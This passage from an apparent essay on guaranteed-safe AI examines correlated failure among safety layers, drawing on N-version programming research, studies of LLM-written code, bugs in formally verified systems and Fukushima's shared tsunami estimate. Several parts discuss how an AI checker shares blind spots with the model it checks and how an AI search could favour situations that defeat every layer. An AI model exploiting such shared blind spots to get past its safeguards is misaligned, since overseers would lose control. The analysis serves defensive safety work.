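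Suppose that one input in a hundred has its points in a straight line, that half of all programmers forget this case, and that nobody makes any other mistake. Then $q(x)$ is 0.5 on these inputs and zero elsewhere, and each program fails with probability $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail with probability $0.005^2 = 0.000025$. The true value is $0.01 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0025$, a hundred times higher. The difference, 0.002475, is the variance of $q(x)$. If one program fails, the input must have its points in a straight line, so the probability that the other fails rises from 0.005 to 0.5.

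Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to programs that people write by deliberately different methods. An input may be hard for one method and easy for another, so each method has its own difficulty function, $q_A(x)$ or $q_B(x)$. The probability of a joint failure becomes

$$E[q_A q_B] = E[q_A]\,E[q_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(q_A, q_B).$$

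The covariance measures whether the two methods find the same inputs hard. Unlike a variance, it can be zero or negative.

Suppose one programmer checks for straight lines by measuring angles, with the error rates above, while a second calculates the area of the triangle the points form. The area is zero in both straight-line cases, so the second programmer has no separate case to forget. But this method may mistake three points very close together for a straight line. Suppose it does so on a different one in a hundred inputs, again with probability 0.5. The table compares this choice with two others that have the same overall failure rate of 0.005.

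| Second program | Covariance | Joint failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Measures angles too, so the same inputs are hard | 0.002475 | 0.0025 |
| Uses a method that errs equally often on every input | 0 | 0.000025 |
| Calculates areas, so different inputs are hard | −0.000025 | 0 |

Choosing a different method does not guarantee a low covariance, because two programmers may both avoid angles and still misunderstand the same sentence of the specification.

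### From programs to safety layers

These results apply to guaranteed-safe AI if the inputs are situations in which the AI system proposes something dangerous and the programs are layers. Then $q(x)$ is the probability that a layer misses the dangerous output in situation $x$. A modelling error makes some situations hard for every layer that relies on the faulty part of the world model. The earlier calculation is a case of Eckhardt and Lee's formula, extended to three layers, in which $q(x)$ is 0.01 when the model is right and 0.6 when it is wrong.

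Proofs can share a failure more completely than programs do. Half of the imagined programmers forgot the straight line, so each new program had an even chance of getting it right. At the invented water plant, every correct proof that relies on the chemistry of the tank will miss the chlorine gas, however many people write one. If the failure probability $q(x)$ is either 0 or 1 in every situation, then $q(x)^2 = q(x)$, and the second layer does not reduce the probability of failure.

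The students also shared less than the layers would. Their programs failed together even though Knight and Leveson believed that none of the common faults came from a defect in the shared specification. Layers may share a world model that is wrong, and the experiment could not have detected an equivalent error. If the specification had described the radar incorrectly, all 27 programs and the reference program could have given the same wrong answer, and the comparison would have recorded a success.

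Littlewood and Miller's covariance suggests that a developer should look for backstops that tend to fail in different situations. Two gas backstops that use the same chemical model tend to fail in the same ones. A backstop that predicts gas concentrations might work better alongside one that forbids any flow between two tanks unless somebody has tested their liquids together. The second can work even if the chemical model omits the reaction, although it relies on a correct plan of the pipes.

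*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to measure such overlap when one AI model writes software and another checks it. Researchers compare how often the checker misses the writer's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted independently. A ratio of one indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates correlated failure. Researchers could test layers the same way, by planting known dangerous outputs and recording which layers pass them. This method cannot reveal overlap on dangers that nobody thinks to plant, such as an unknown reaction.

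Like the three-layer calculation, these formulas do not account for an AI system that searches for plans. In the second row of the last table, where the covariance is zero, the joint failure probability is 0.000025 on average but $0.5 \times 0.005 = 0.0025$ on the inputs that are hard for the first program. A search that favours such inputs could therefore raise the failure rate a hundredfold. Protecting against search requires that no situation be hard for both layers, which is stricter than zero covariance.

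### A channel that may be perfect

Engineers can sometimes multiply two probabilities without assuming that two safeguards fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show how in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. A channel is a safeguard that can bring the system to a safe state without help from the other. Channel A is complex and presumably contains faults, so engineers can only estimate its failure rate $p_A$. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail however long it operates. Let $p_B$ be the probability that B is not perfect.

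The argument begins with a pessimistic assumption. If B is imperfect, suppose that it fails on every demand on which A fails. Both channels can then fail only when A fails on the demand and B is imperfect, so

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

The two probabilities can be multiplied because B's probability of being imperfect is the same for every demand, even though A is more likely to fail on hard ones. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, one of the two quantities doesn't vary with $x$, so the covariance is zero. If A fails on one demand in a thousand and B has a 1% probability of being imperfect, the probability that the system fails on a given demand is at most one in 100,000.

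Replacing $p_B$ with B's failure rate would be wrong. B might fail on only one demand in a million, but if A also fails on that demand, multiplying the two rates gives far too low a probability that both fail.

The bound also treats $p_A$ and $p_B$ as known. In practice an assessor is uncertain about both, and the same fact may make both worse. If the engineers have misunderstood what the whole system must do, for example, A may fail often and B is probably imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability $C$ that a common error makes both channels fail. If the assessor's remaining doubts about A and B are independent, the bound becomes

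$$C + (1-C)\,P_A P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's estimates of the two probabilities if there is no common error. With $C$ at one in a thousand and the other figures as before, the bound is about 0.00101. Nearly all of it comes from $C$, so making either channel better would hardly help.

A formal proof can show that a backstop is perfect only relative to the world model. That is not enough to make the backstop an ideal channel B, because Littlewood and Rushby's bound concerns real failures and so requires perfection in the world.

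Suppose a proof has a one in 10,000 chance of being faulty, and the world model has a 2% chance of containing an error that defeats the backstop. Another layer, corresponding to channel A, misses 1% of dangerous outputs if the model is right and 60% if it contains the error, or 2.18% overall. A developer who considers only faulty proofs would multiply 0.0218 by 0.0001 and claim a bound of about 0.000002.

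Including the modelling error raises the backstop's probability of imperfection to about 0.0201 and the product to about 0.0004. This is still too low, because the same error weakens the other layer. The correct bound comes from treating the two cases separately:

$$0.02 \times 0.6 + 0.98 \times 0.0001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.012.$$

That is about 27 times the corrected product and more than 5,000 times the developer's original claim.

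A proved backstop can qualify if it depends on a small part of the world that people can check directly. For the water plant's stop signal, $p_B$ should include the probability that the wiring diagram is wrong. The engineers should also estimate the other layer's miss rate from operating experience, because errors in the shared model would affect any estimate derived from it. Even then, only the design can be perfect. A real valve can stick, and the engineers have to account for that separately.

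### Repeating the experiment with language models

Language models can write programs far more cheaply than students can, and researchers have started to ask whether those programs fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with its original specification. They used 23 models in five coding tools and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

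On a million inputs, at least two of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they form an obtuse triangle. This mistake appeared in all three languages.

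Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful. It does help on average, but it cut failures about threefold, compared with about nineteenfold for the students' programs. Voting corrected most failures of the worst individual program, which failed 10,469 times on its own. It cannot correct a mistake that most programs in a group make, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. In each of the three languages, at least two programs also failed together on exactly 419 inputs.

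In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of tasks. They selected 224 programming-contest problems that were neither trivial nor hopeless for language models. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts for each combination. They discarded the 41% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had screened their students' programs.

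If two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is $F_iF_j/T$. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on edge cases. The formula assumes that all tests are equally hard, so some of the excess may reflect differences in difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee described this mechanism, and it still causes shared failures in a system that relies on several programs.

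Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes. They counted a group as correct on a problem only if its majority passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. They divided the actual gain by the gain expected if the programs failed independently, so a value of one means that voting produced the full expected gain.

| How the group was chosen | Share of the expected gain, three programs | Share of the expected gain, five programs |
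|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| One model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model made the most difference, and changing the prompt made very little. The least correlated pair of models kept 0.59 of the expected gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. But diversity did not make up for weaker programs. The most reliable pair of models reached 0.97, while the better model in that pair reached 0.98 alone.

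The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of using overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged in it. Programs that fail in different ways can therefore share a cause. The twelve models did not include the largest systems, so the exact figures may not apply to those. The stronger models in the study had less in common with other models, but separate attempts by one strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs. Similar correlations matter when language models judge each other's work.

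Almeida and colleagues found larger benefits when they paired programs from very different sources. They used programs for three older contest problems, some submitted by people years ago and others written by fourteen language models. As with safety layers, a pair failed only if both programs failed. On one problem, at an average individual failure rate of one in 10,000, pairing two human-written programs reduced failures about 168-fold, pairing two model-written programs about 3,300-fold, and pairing one of each about 6,300-fold. If the programs had failed independently, pairing would have reduced failures 10,000-fold.

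For some selections of programs on this problem, mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would, an example of the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller's model allows. On another problem, at a failure rate of one in 100,000, mixed pairs reduced failures by a factor of only 407, whereas independence would give a factor of 100,000. The largest reduction factors also need caution, because at such low failure rates a single remaining type of fault can determine the result.

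## Formally verified software that failed through its assumptions

Knight and Leveson's students made mistakes in their code. A formal proof can rule out such mistakes, but only relative to a specification and a model of the program's network, disk and processor. Bugs found in formally verified software therefore give some evidence about which of these assumptions are wrong and how many proved properties each one affects.

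Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. In these systems, several servers hold copies of the same data so that the service can survive the loss of some servers. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies in agreement. IronFleet and Verdi are meant to provide linearizability, meaning clients get the answers a single server would give if it handled one request at a time. Chapar is meant to provide a weaker property, causal consistency, under which anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause.

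The proofs cover the protocol code. Unverified code called the shim layer connects it to the network and the disk, and the proofs assume that the shim behaves in certain ways. The researchers read the source code to look for such assumptions. They also ran the servers while a testing tool duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned spurious errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others.

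They found 16 bugs, distributed as follows.

| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer and the resources it relies on | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Protocol logic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a considerable achievement for formal proof. Over more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs and found none. A sample of bug reports from a single year for four unverified systems in practical use included 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. The comparison is rough, because those systems are larger and have many more users, and Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the counts directly. But the result fits the experience with CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof of correctness. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified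 Compiler* (2022), none of the problems people found were in its verified parts.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component can violate a proved property only if its developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier that hides the first from the proof. The shim has no proof to catch mistakes, so a single one can cause a failure.

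One of Verdi's bugs was in a function that lists the entries missing from a server's log. The function crashed when the server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The verification tools had generated it from proved code, and its logic was correct, but it ran out of stack memory. The proof did not consider how much memory the function would use.

### A message that arrives twice

Chapar implements published algorithms that assume a reliable network, where each message arrives once. Its servers, however, exchange updates through UDP, a simple internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Before a server applies an update, it checks that it has already applied every earlier update on which the new one depends. On a reliable network this check is enough. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case in which it fails:

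1. Client A stores the value "NA" under a key, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key.
3. The network delivers another copy of A's first message. Everything that this message depends on has already happened, so the server accepts it and overwrites "Request" with "NA".
4. Client C reads "Reply" under the second key, then "NA" under the first.

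Client C has seen the effect without its cause, which causal consistency forbids. The same duplicate can also break monotonic reads, the guarantee that once a client has read a newer value, it will not later get an older one. Chapar's developers check programs that use the store as well. If a program is correct only on a causally consistent store, the assumption it depends on no longer holds, even though its code is unchanged.

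In the earlier notation, $W(a)$ contains a course of events in which the message arrives twice, and $M(a)$ does not. A separate proof of monotonic reads on the same network model would have added nothing, because it would also have excluded the duplicate message. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that causal consistency holds if the network has the properties their model states. They suggested changing either the system, by adding acknowledgements or replacing UDP, or the model, by allowing messages to arrive out of order.

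The assumption of a reliable network also hid a different failure. If UDP loses an update, the receiving server never shows it to clients and may hold back later updates that depend on it. This did not contradict Chapar's proofs, because the developers had not tried to prove that every update eventually arrives.

### How many properties each bug affected

Six of the eleven bugs in the shim row, including the lost update, only made servers crash or stop responding. Neither Verdi nor Chapar had a proof that servers keep responding, and a crashed server gives no wrong answers, so these bugs left the proved properties intact. They may still matter to users, who replicate data to keep the service available.

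The bug in IronFleet's specification affected only one guarantee. Clients often resend a request when they get no reply, and most applications expect the servers to carry it out only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they did not take linearizability to include this guarantee.

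A bug in Verdi's recovery code did wider damage. A Verdi server saves a snapshot of its data every thousand events and reads it back after a crash. If the server could not open the file, it treated the snapshot as missing. A temporary error, such as too many open files, could therefore make the server restart and answer as if none of the earlier requests had happened. Any property about those requests depended on the server recovering its data.

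The most complete failure came from IronFleet's tools. The prover, the program that searches for proofs, could not start because the copy supplied with IronFleet came with incompatible libraries. The build tool stopped reading after a message that verification had finished without errors, so it missed the next message, which reported that the prover had crashed. It would therefore declare any program verified, even one that asserted something false. Such a run gave no evidence for any of the properties it was supposed to check, whatever model they used.

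Fonseca and colleagues turned their tests into a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They built it after finding the bugs, so this figure doesn't predict how many new ones it would catch. One of its tools is still useful for safety specifications because it can expose a requirement that nobody wrote down. It deliberately damages a program and checks whether the damaged version still passes verification. The tool needed between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average to rediscover the omission in IronFleet, depending on which function it altered.

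### A Wi-Fi key installed twice

When a device joins a Wi-Fi network that uses the WPA2 security standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point. This handshake confirms the identity of both sides and gives them a session key for encrypting their data. Researchers had proved that the session key stays private and that neither side can be impersonated.

In 2017, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* described a serious weakness that violates neither property. The proofs did not model when a device should install the session key (start using it for encryption). A device could install the same key several times, each time resetting counters that the encryption needs to be secure. The encrypted data might therefore be exposed even though the key stayed secret.

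A duplicate message made a proved conclusion about Chapar false, whereas the proved conclusions about WPA2 remained true. The harm in WPA2 occurred where the handshake hands over to the encryption. A proof that the encryption keeps data secret would have to assume that the counters never repeat, and the handshake proofs did not establish this. Further specifications for the same handshake model would not have helped, because the model had no event for installing a key.

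*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, published in 2020, remedied this with a larger model, the first detailed enough to detect the weakness. The model includes the handshake, the encryption, a power-saving mode and how they interact. The analysis took about twelve person-months, much of it spent understanding the standard, which fills more than 3,000 pages with its patches. The analysis found no attacks on the session keys once devices were patched. By then the researchers knew which mechanisms the earlier models had left out, an advantage that the designers of a new world model would not have.

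### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Its developers have proved that its C code does what its specification requires, and for some processors they have extended the proof to the compiled program. They have also proved integrity (a program can't change what it has no permission to change) and confidentiality (a program can't learn another's secrets).

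The team publishes its own list of premises in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are:

- About 340 lines of assembly code, in the version for ARM processors, are correct.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches and its tables of memory addresses.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a consistent state.
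- Devices that can write to memory directly, without going through the processor, are absent or do not misbehave.
- The hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak.

The team writes of the last premise, "We know this not to be the case." Processors keep recently used data in fast memory, so how long one program waits can depend on what another has done, which creates a timing channel. The model covers places where the kernel stores information, but not how long operations take. The confidentiality proof is still valid, but its conclusion holds only for the channels in the model.

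Some of these premises support more proofs than others. Only the confidentiality proof uses the premise about leaks, so a timing channel would not affect the proofs of correctness and integrity. A device that overwrites the kernel's memory could undermine the guarantees of all three, which makes memory corruption a shared cause of failure. Developers could similarly list which safety layers depend on each premise to decide which premises to examine first, although the list could include only premises that somebody had noticed.

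The team considers a faulty proof much less likely than a faulty assumption. It also accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to validate them by means other than proof. The provably compliant hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would also depend on such assumptions.

Researchers have since begun to bring timing into the model. Time protection is a set of operating-system mechanisms designed to stop information from leaking between programs through timing. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) formalises these mechanisms, and the hardware features they need, in a way that connects to seL4's existing proofs about information flow. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, works on how to show that the kernel's C code uses only the memory addresses allowed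 to it, given that a Haskell model of the kernel does.

Hardware may not conform even to a better model. Researchers found that the x86 and Arm processors they tested lacked ways to clear some of their internal state, so some timing channels could not be closed. A proof that assumes complete clearing would not apply to such processors.

### Faults in recent proofs, including those written by AI

Most of the faults reported in 2026 were still in specifications, unproved components and tools. This was also true of software that AI systems wrote and proved.

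In June 2026, Lean (2026) presented a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that an AI had converted from C and proved correct without human help. If $C$ compresses data and $D$ decompresses it, the main theorem is

$$D(C(d)) = d$$

for all data $d$ up to a size limit. Two months earlier, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* had reported an attempt to break the program. A Claude agent ran it more than 105 million times on altered and hostile inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it did find two faults outside it.

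One fault was in the part of the program that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had written any theorems. This code used the size the archive declared without checking it, and could crash while trying to reserve that much memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requested an enormous amount of memory, the calculated total overflowed to a small number, and the runtime reserved far too little. Data could then spill into neighbouring memory. Every Lean program that stores data in byte arrays relied on the same function, so otherwise unrelated programs shared this fault.

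The theorem was true, but it covers only archives that the program's own compressor produced. A hostile file need not be $C(d)$ for any $d$, so the theorem may not apply to it. The test looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so it is strong evidence that the code handles memory safely but weaker evidence that its specifications are complete.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean bug that is an unusually pure example of a modelling error. For each function, Lean has a logical definition, which proofs use, and compiled code, which runs faster. The two disagreed for a function that extracts part of a text. If the requested part began at an extremely large position, the logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original.

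Lean can prove some statements by running compiled code and trusting the result. The investigators proved by logic that the piece was empty and by running the code that it was not. This small mismatch between a model and the code it described gave them a contradiction, from which they could prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, and any specification. Only proofs that trust compiled code were affected, and Lean lists this trust among a proof's assumptions when a user asks for them.

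Recent bugs have also affected the core of the checker. Fonseca and colleagues found no critical bugs in the parts of the verifiers that reason about proofs, although they had not set out to search those parts. The July 2026 bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was in Lean's kernel. Less than a week before fixing it, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). As AI systems make it easier to search for such bugs, developers can rely less on nobody stumbling upon them.

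People disagree about how to count faults when the specification itself is wrong. The company Cryspen has partly verified the cryptographic library libcrux. In February 2026, after several bugs had come to light, Bhargavan (2026) wrote on the company's behalf in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had found any in the verified code. He described a similar pattern in HACL*, an older library he had worked on. In nine years of use, its developers had twice found bugs in the specifications, and users had more often found bugs in unverified connecting code.

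Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) disputed the claim about libcrux. A later preprint by the same author, Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026), lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the four was a wrong specification of multiplication, which undermined the proofs for a version of the code optimised for certain processors. Kobeissi is in open conflict with CE Labs, so an independent count would be useful, but both accounts place most faults outside the proofs. Whether a wrong specification counts as a bug in "verified code" is partly a matter of definition, but for anyone who relies on the software, it is a failed assumption.

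Kobeissi has also examined hax, the tool that translates libcrux's source code into the language Cryspen uses to prove properties of it. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports several types of gap between the source code and the translation. Every property Cryspen proves this way depends on the translation.

AI systems can also produce proofs that establish very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a language model, here Claude Opus 4.7, solves programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of simple problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, the statement of what a program's result must satisfy. For these programs, the verifier checked properties such as termination, but not whether the answer was right. The original method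 had not asked for postconditions, so the result is more a warning about what "verified" can mean than a failure of the model.

The researchers' own system requires at least one postcondition that refers to a separately written specification. Between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests, depending on the problem set. Faulty tests or translation errors may explain some of these failures, but weak specifications are an obvious candidate. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative, so a program that always returns zero satisfies it.

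People also make such mistakes. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports errors in specifications that programmers had written for C code at Amazon Web Services. Some of these errors had survived for years despite code review and measurements of test coverage. The researchers found some of them by checking whether the program could ever reach the postcondition.

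## Fukushima Daiichi: several safety layers and one estimate of the flood

seL4's developers publish the premises behind their proofs, so anyone can see which proofs share one. Physical safeguards can also share a premise, and it may be harder to spot. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan, most of the equipment that kept the reactors cool depended on one estimate of how high a tsunami could reach. On 11 March 2011 the water rose to more than twice that height.

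After a reactor shuts down and the chain reaction stops, radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay and produce heat. The fuel melts unless something carries this decay heat away. Nuclear engineers safeguard the cooling with several levels of protection that are supposed to be independent, an approach called defence in depth. In a 2015 report, the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that the flood had struck the first three levels at once.

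### What the earthquake and the flood disabled

Three of the plant's six reactors, Units 1 to 3, were running when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46, and they shut down automatically. Units 4 to 6 were already shut down for maintenance. The earthquake cut all grid power, partly because, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, transmission towers collapsed. The designers had planned for this, and the emergency diesel generators started at all six units. The largest wave arrived about 50 minutes after the earthquake.

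| Layer | After the earthquake | After the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Power from the grid | Lost at all units | Still lost |
| Seawater pumps, which cool ten of the 13 generators and carry heat out to sea | Working | Flooded on the shoreline |
| Emergency generators and the switchgear that distributes their power | Working | One generator still supplying power, at Unit 6 |
| Batteries for instruments and valves | Working | Lost within 15 minutes at Units 1, 2 and 4 |
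| Reactor cooling that needs no mains or generator power | Working at Units 1 to 3 | Apparently lost at once at Unit 1; lasted about 34 hours at Unit 3 and 68 at Unit 2 |

At Unit 1, the operators had just closed a valve to stop the reactor from cooling too quickly. Then the power failed, and they could no longer tell which valves were open. The core was probably damaged within five hours. The fuel in Units 2 and 3 melted later, after their remaining cooling systems stopped.

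The shaking at Units 1 to 5 was also stronger than the designers had estimated. The IAEA found no indication that it caused notable damage to safety equipment, and credits the generous margins in Japanese earthquake design. Those margins made up for the underestimate, but the plant had no comparable margin against flooding.

NAIIC, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament, was less sure in 2012 that the earthquake had done so little damage, and thought a small coolant leak at Unit 1 was possible. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, went further and wrote that evidence of severe damage before the tsunami was mounting. The IAEA's finding deserves more weight because the agency could draw on three more years of investigation. A leak at Unit 1 would not explain why five units lost their generators, which ran until the water came.

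### How high the water could reach

The operating company, TEPCO, gives the elevations that connect these failures. The seawater pumps stood 4 m above the site's reference sea level. The ground was at 10 m around Units 1 to 4 and at 13 m around Units 5 and 6. Much of the switchgear was in basements, so it was safe only if no wave flooded the ground above it.

The estimates of the highest tsunami changed over the plant's lifetime, as IAEA describes.

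| Estimate or event | Basis | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | Wave measured at a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile | 3.1 m |
| Seawalls | Highest tsunami they were designed to stop | 5.5 m |
| TEPCO's 2009 estimate | Newer data on tides and the shape of the seabed | 6.1 m |
| TEPCO's trial calculation, between 2007 and 2009 | Earthquake of magnitude 8.3 off the Fukushima coast | About 15 m |
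| 11 March 2011 | Earthquake of magnitude 9.0 | 14–15 m |

The first and third estimates both assumed that no tsunami would start in the nearby part of the Japan Trench, where one tectonic plate slides under another, so they were less independent than they look. The original designers had no records of tsunamis starting there and took this as support for the low figure. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunamis, which assumed that no earthquake in the trench directly off the plant would cause one. Every reassessment that used this method inherited the assumption, however good its data on tides and the seabed.

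Japanese seismologists knew that larger earthquakes were possible elsewhere. The plant's designers based their flood estimate on the wave that the magnitude 9.5 Chilean earthquake sent across the Pacific, but they did not consider what would happen if such an earthquake occurred off Fukushima, which has a similar geological setting.

The trial calculation did include a nearby earthquake. It used a government research body's source model, which did not rely only on historical tsunamis. The calculation underestimated the earthquake but came close to the actual height of the water, and it showed the main buildings flooded. TEPCO and the regulator decided that the question needed more study. TEPCO and other power companies asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose own method was in doubt, to review the source models. The review was still under way in March 2011. TEPCO raised some pump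 motors because of the 6.1 m estimate, but it took no interim measures against the trial calculation's higher estimate, and the regulator did not require any.

The two models disagreed, and the one that predicted danger had no effect on the plant's defences, so NAIIC had reason to call the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster". If the plant had been required to be safe under every plausible model, TEPCO would have had to respond to the trial calculation by either protecting the basements or showing that the new model was implausible. A second model provides protection only if somebody has decided in advance what to do when it disagrees with the first.

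In 1991 a corroded pipe at Unit 1 leaked 20 cubic metres of water an hour, and some of it entered a room that housed emergency power equipment. The leak was also a warning, independent of any theory of tsunamis, that water from any source could disable the generators and switchgear in the basement. TEPCO's later risk assessments still left out flooding.

The layers had different limits, but each was a limit on the height of the water. A wave of 8 m would probably have flooded the seawater pumps, disabling the ten generators they cooled, but left the basements of Units 1 to 4 dry. If one layer fails when the water passes 6 m and another when it passes 10 m, the probability that a flood disables both is the probability that the water passes 10 m, and the first layer does nothing to reduce it.

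### One generator that kept running

Three of the 13 emergency generators, one each at Units 2, 4 and 6, were air-cooled and so did not need the seawater pumps. All three apparently survived the flood undamaged, but only the one at Unit 6 could still deliver power.

The other two stood on the ground floor of a shared spent-fuel building. Water damaged their switchgear in the basement. Unit 6's air-cooled generator was in a separate building on higher ground, and the generator and its power connections stayed intact.

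The comparison shows the difference between using diverse equipment and relying on diverse assumptions. Air cooling removed the assumption that the pumps on the shore would keep working, but not the assumption that the basements of Units 1 to 4 would stay dry. The generator at Unit 6 relied on neither assumption, but it still depended on the flood estimate. The water reached 14 to 15 m in places, higher than the ground around Unit 6, and a larger wave could have disabled this generator too.

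Workers later ran power from Unit 6 to a pump at Unit 5, and water began to flow into that reactor early on 14 March. TEPCO also credits batteries and power supply trucks with sparing the two units major damage. Both units had also been shut down for some time and produced much less heat than the reactors that had been running, so the operators had days to improvise.

### What a beta factor measures

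Nuclear risk analysts do not assume that redundant machines fail independently. The beta-factor model is their simplest correction. Let $Q$ be the probability that one generator fails to start when needed. The model assigns a fraction $\beta$ of these failures to shared causes that stop every generator in the group, and treats the rest as independent. For two generators,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta Q + \bigl((1-\beta)Q\bigr)^2.$$

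*Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) provides realistic numbers. Its alpha-factor model extends the same idea to larger groups, with separate fractions for failures of two machines, three machines and so on. For two generators that operators test in turn, it gives the same shared term, $\beta Q$. With $Q = 0.00222$ and $\beta = 0.0087$, the shared term is about 0.000019 and the independent term about 0.000005. Both generators fail to start about once in 41,000 demands, compared with once in 203,000 if their failures were independent. Fewer than 1% of each generator's failures have a shared cause, but these account for about four fifths of the joint failures.

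The value of $\beta$ comes from records of past failures. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, fitted such parameters to events at American plants from 2006 to 2020, for use in risk studies, including the regulator's own models. Shared failures are rare. For generators that failed to start, Degonish lists one shared failure and about 145 independent ones. These figures alone would give a $\beta$ of 0.0068. Combining them with earlier data on many kinds of component raises it to 0.0087.

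Such records are useful for studying shared causes that recur, such as a maintenance mistake that crews repeat on both machines, but they provide little information about rare floods. About a hundred American reactors operated over those fifteen years, for a total of about 1,500 reactor-years. If each reactor faced a disabling flood once in 5,000 years on average, we would expect 0.3 floods in the record, and most such records would contain none.

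Nor can a larger $\beta$ stand in for the missing flood. Even if $\beta$ were 1, the model would put the probability that both generators fail at $Q$, or 0.00222, because it only divides up failures that a single generator already has in ordinary service. Suppose instead that 1% of the occasions when a plant needs its generators follow an earthquake whose wave floods the switchgear. The joint failure probability is then

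$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.000024 \approx 0.010,$$

or more than 400 times the beta-factor result. The 1% is invented, but a plant on a coast where large earthquakes cut the grid and also raise tsunamis can't assume that it is negligible.

Analysts do not normally use $\beta$ to account for flooding. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) treats common-cause failure in its volume on internal events and covers external events in a separate volume. Analysts model a flood by estimating how often water reaches a given height and listing the equipment below that height. This is the right way to include floods, but it makes the calculated risk depend on the frequency estimate. If the hazard model rules out a 15 m wave, the calculated risk from such a wave is zero, however carefully analysts have fitted $\beta$.

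The beta-factor model can also leave out shared failures because of how an analyst groups components. NRC guidance describes a common-cause group as components that are usually similar in, for example, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. An analyst might reasonably put air-cooled and water-cooled generators into different groups, and the model would then count no shared failures between them. That would be correct for faults in the cooling system, but at Units 2 and 4 it would have left out the shared failures caused by water in the basement.

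### Backstops that do not depend on the cause

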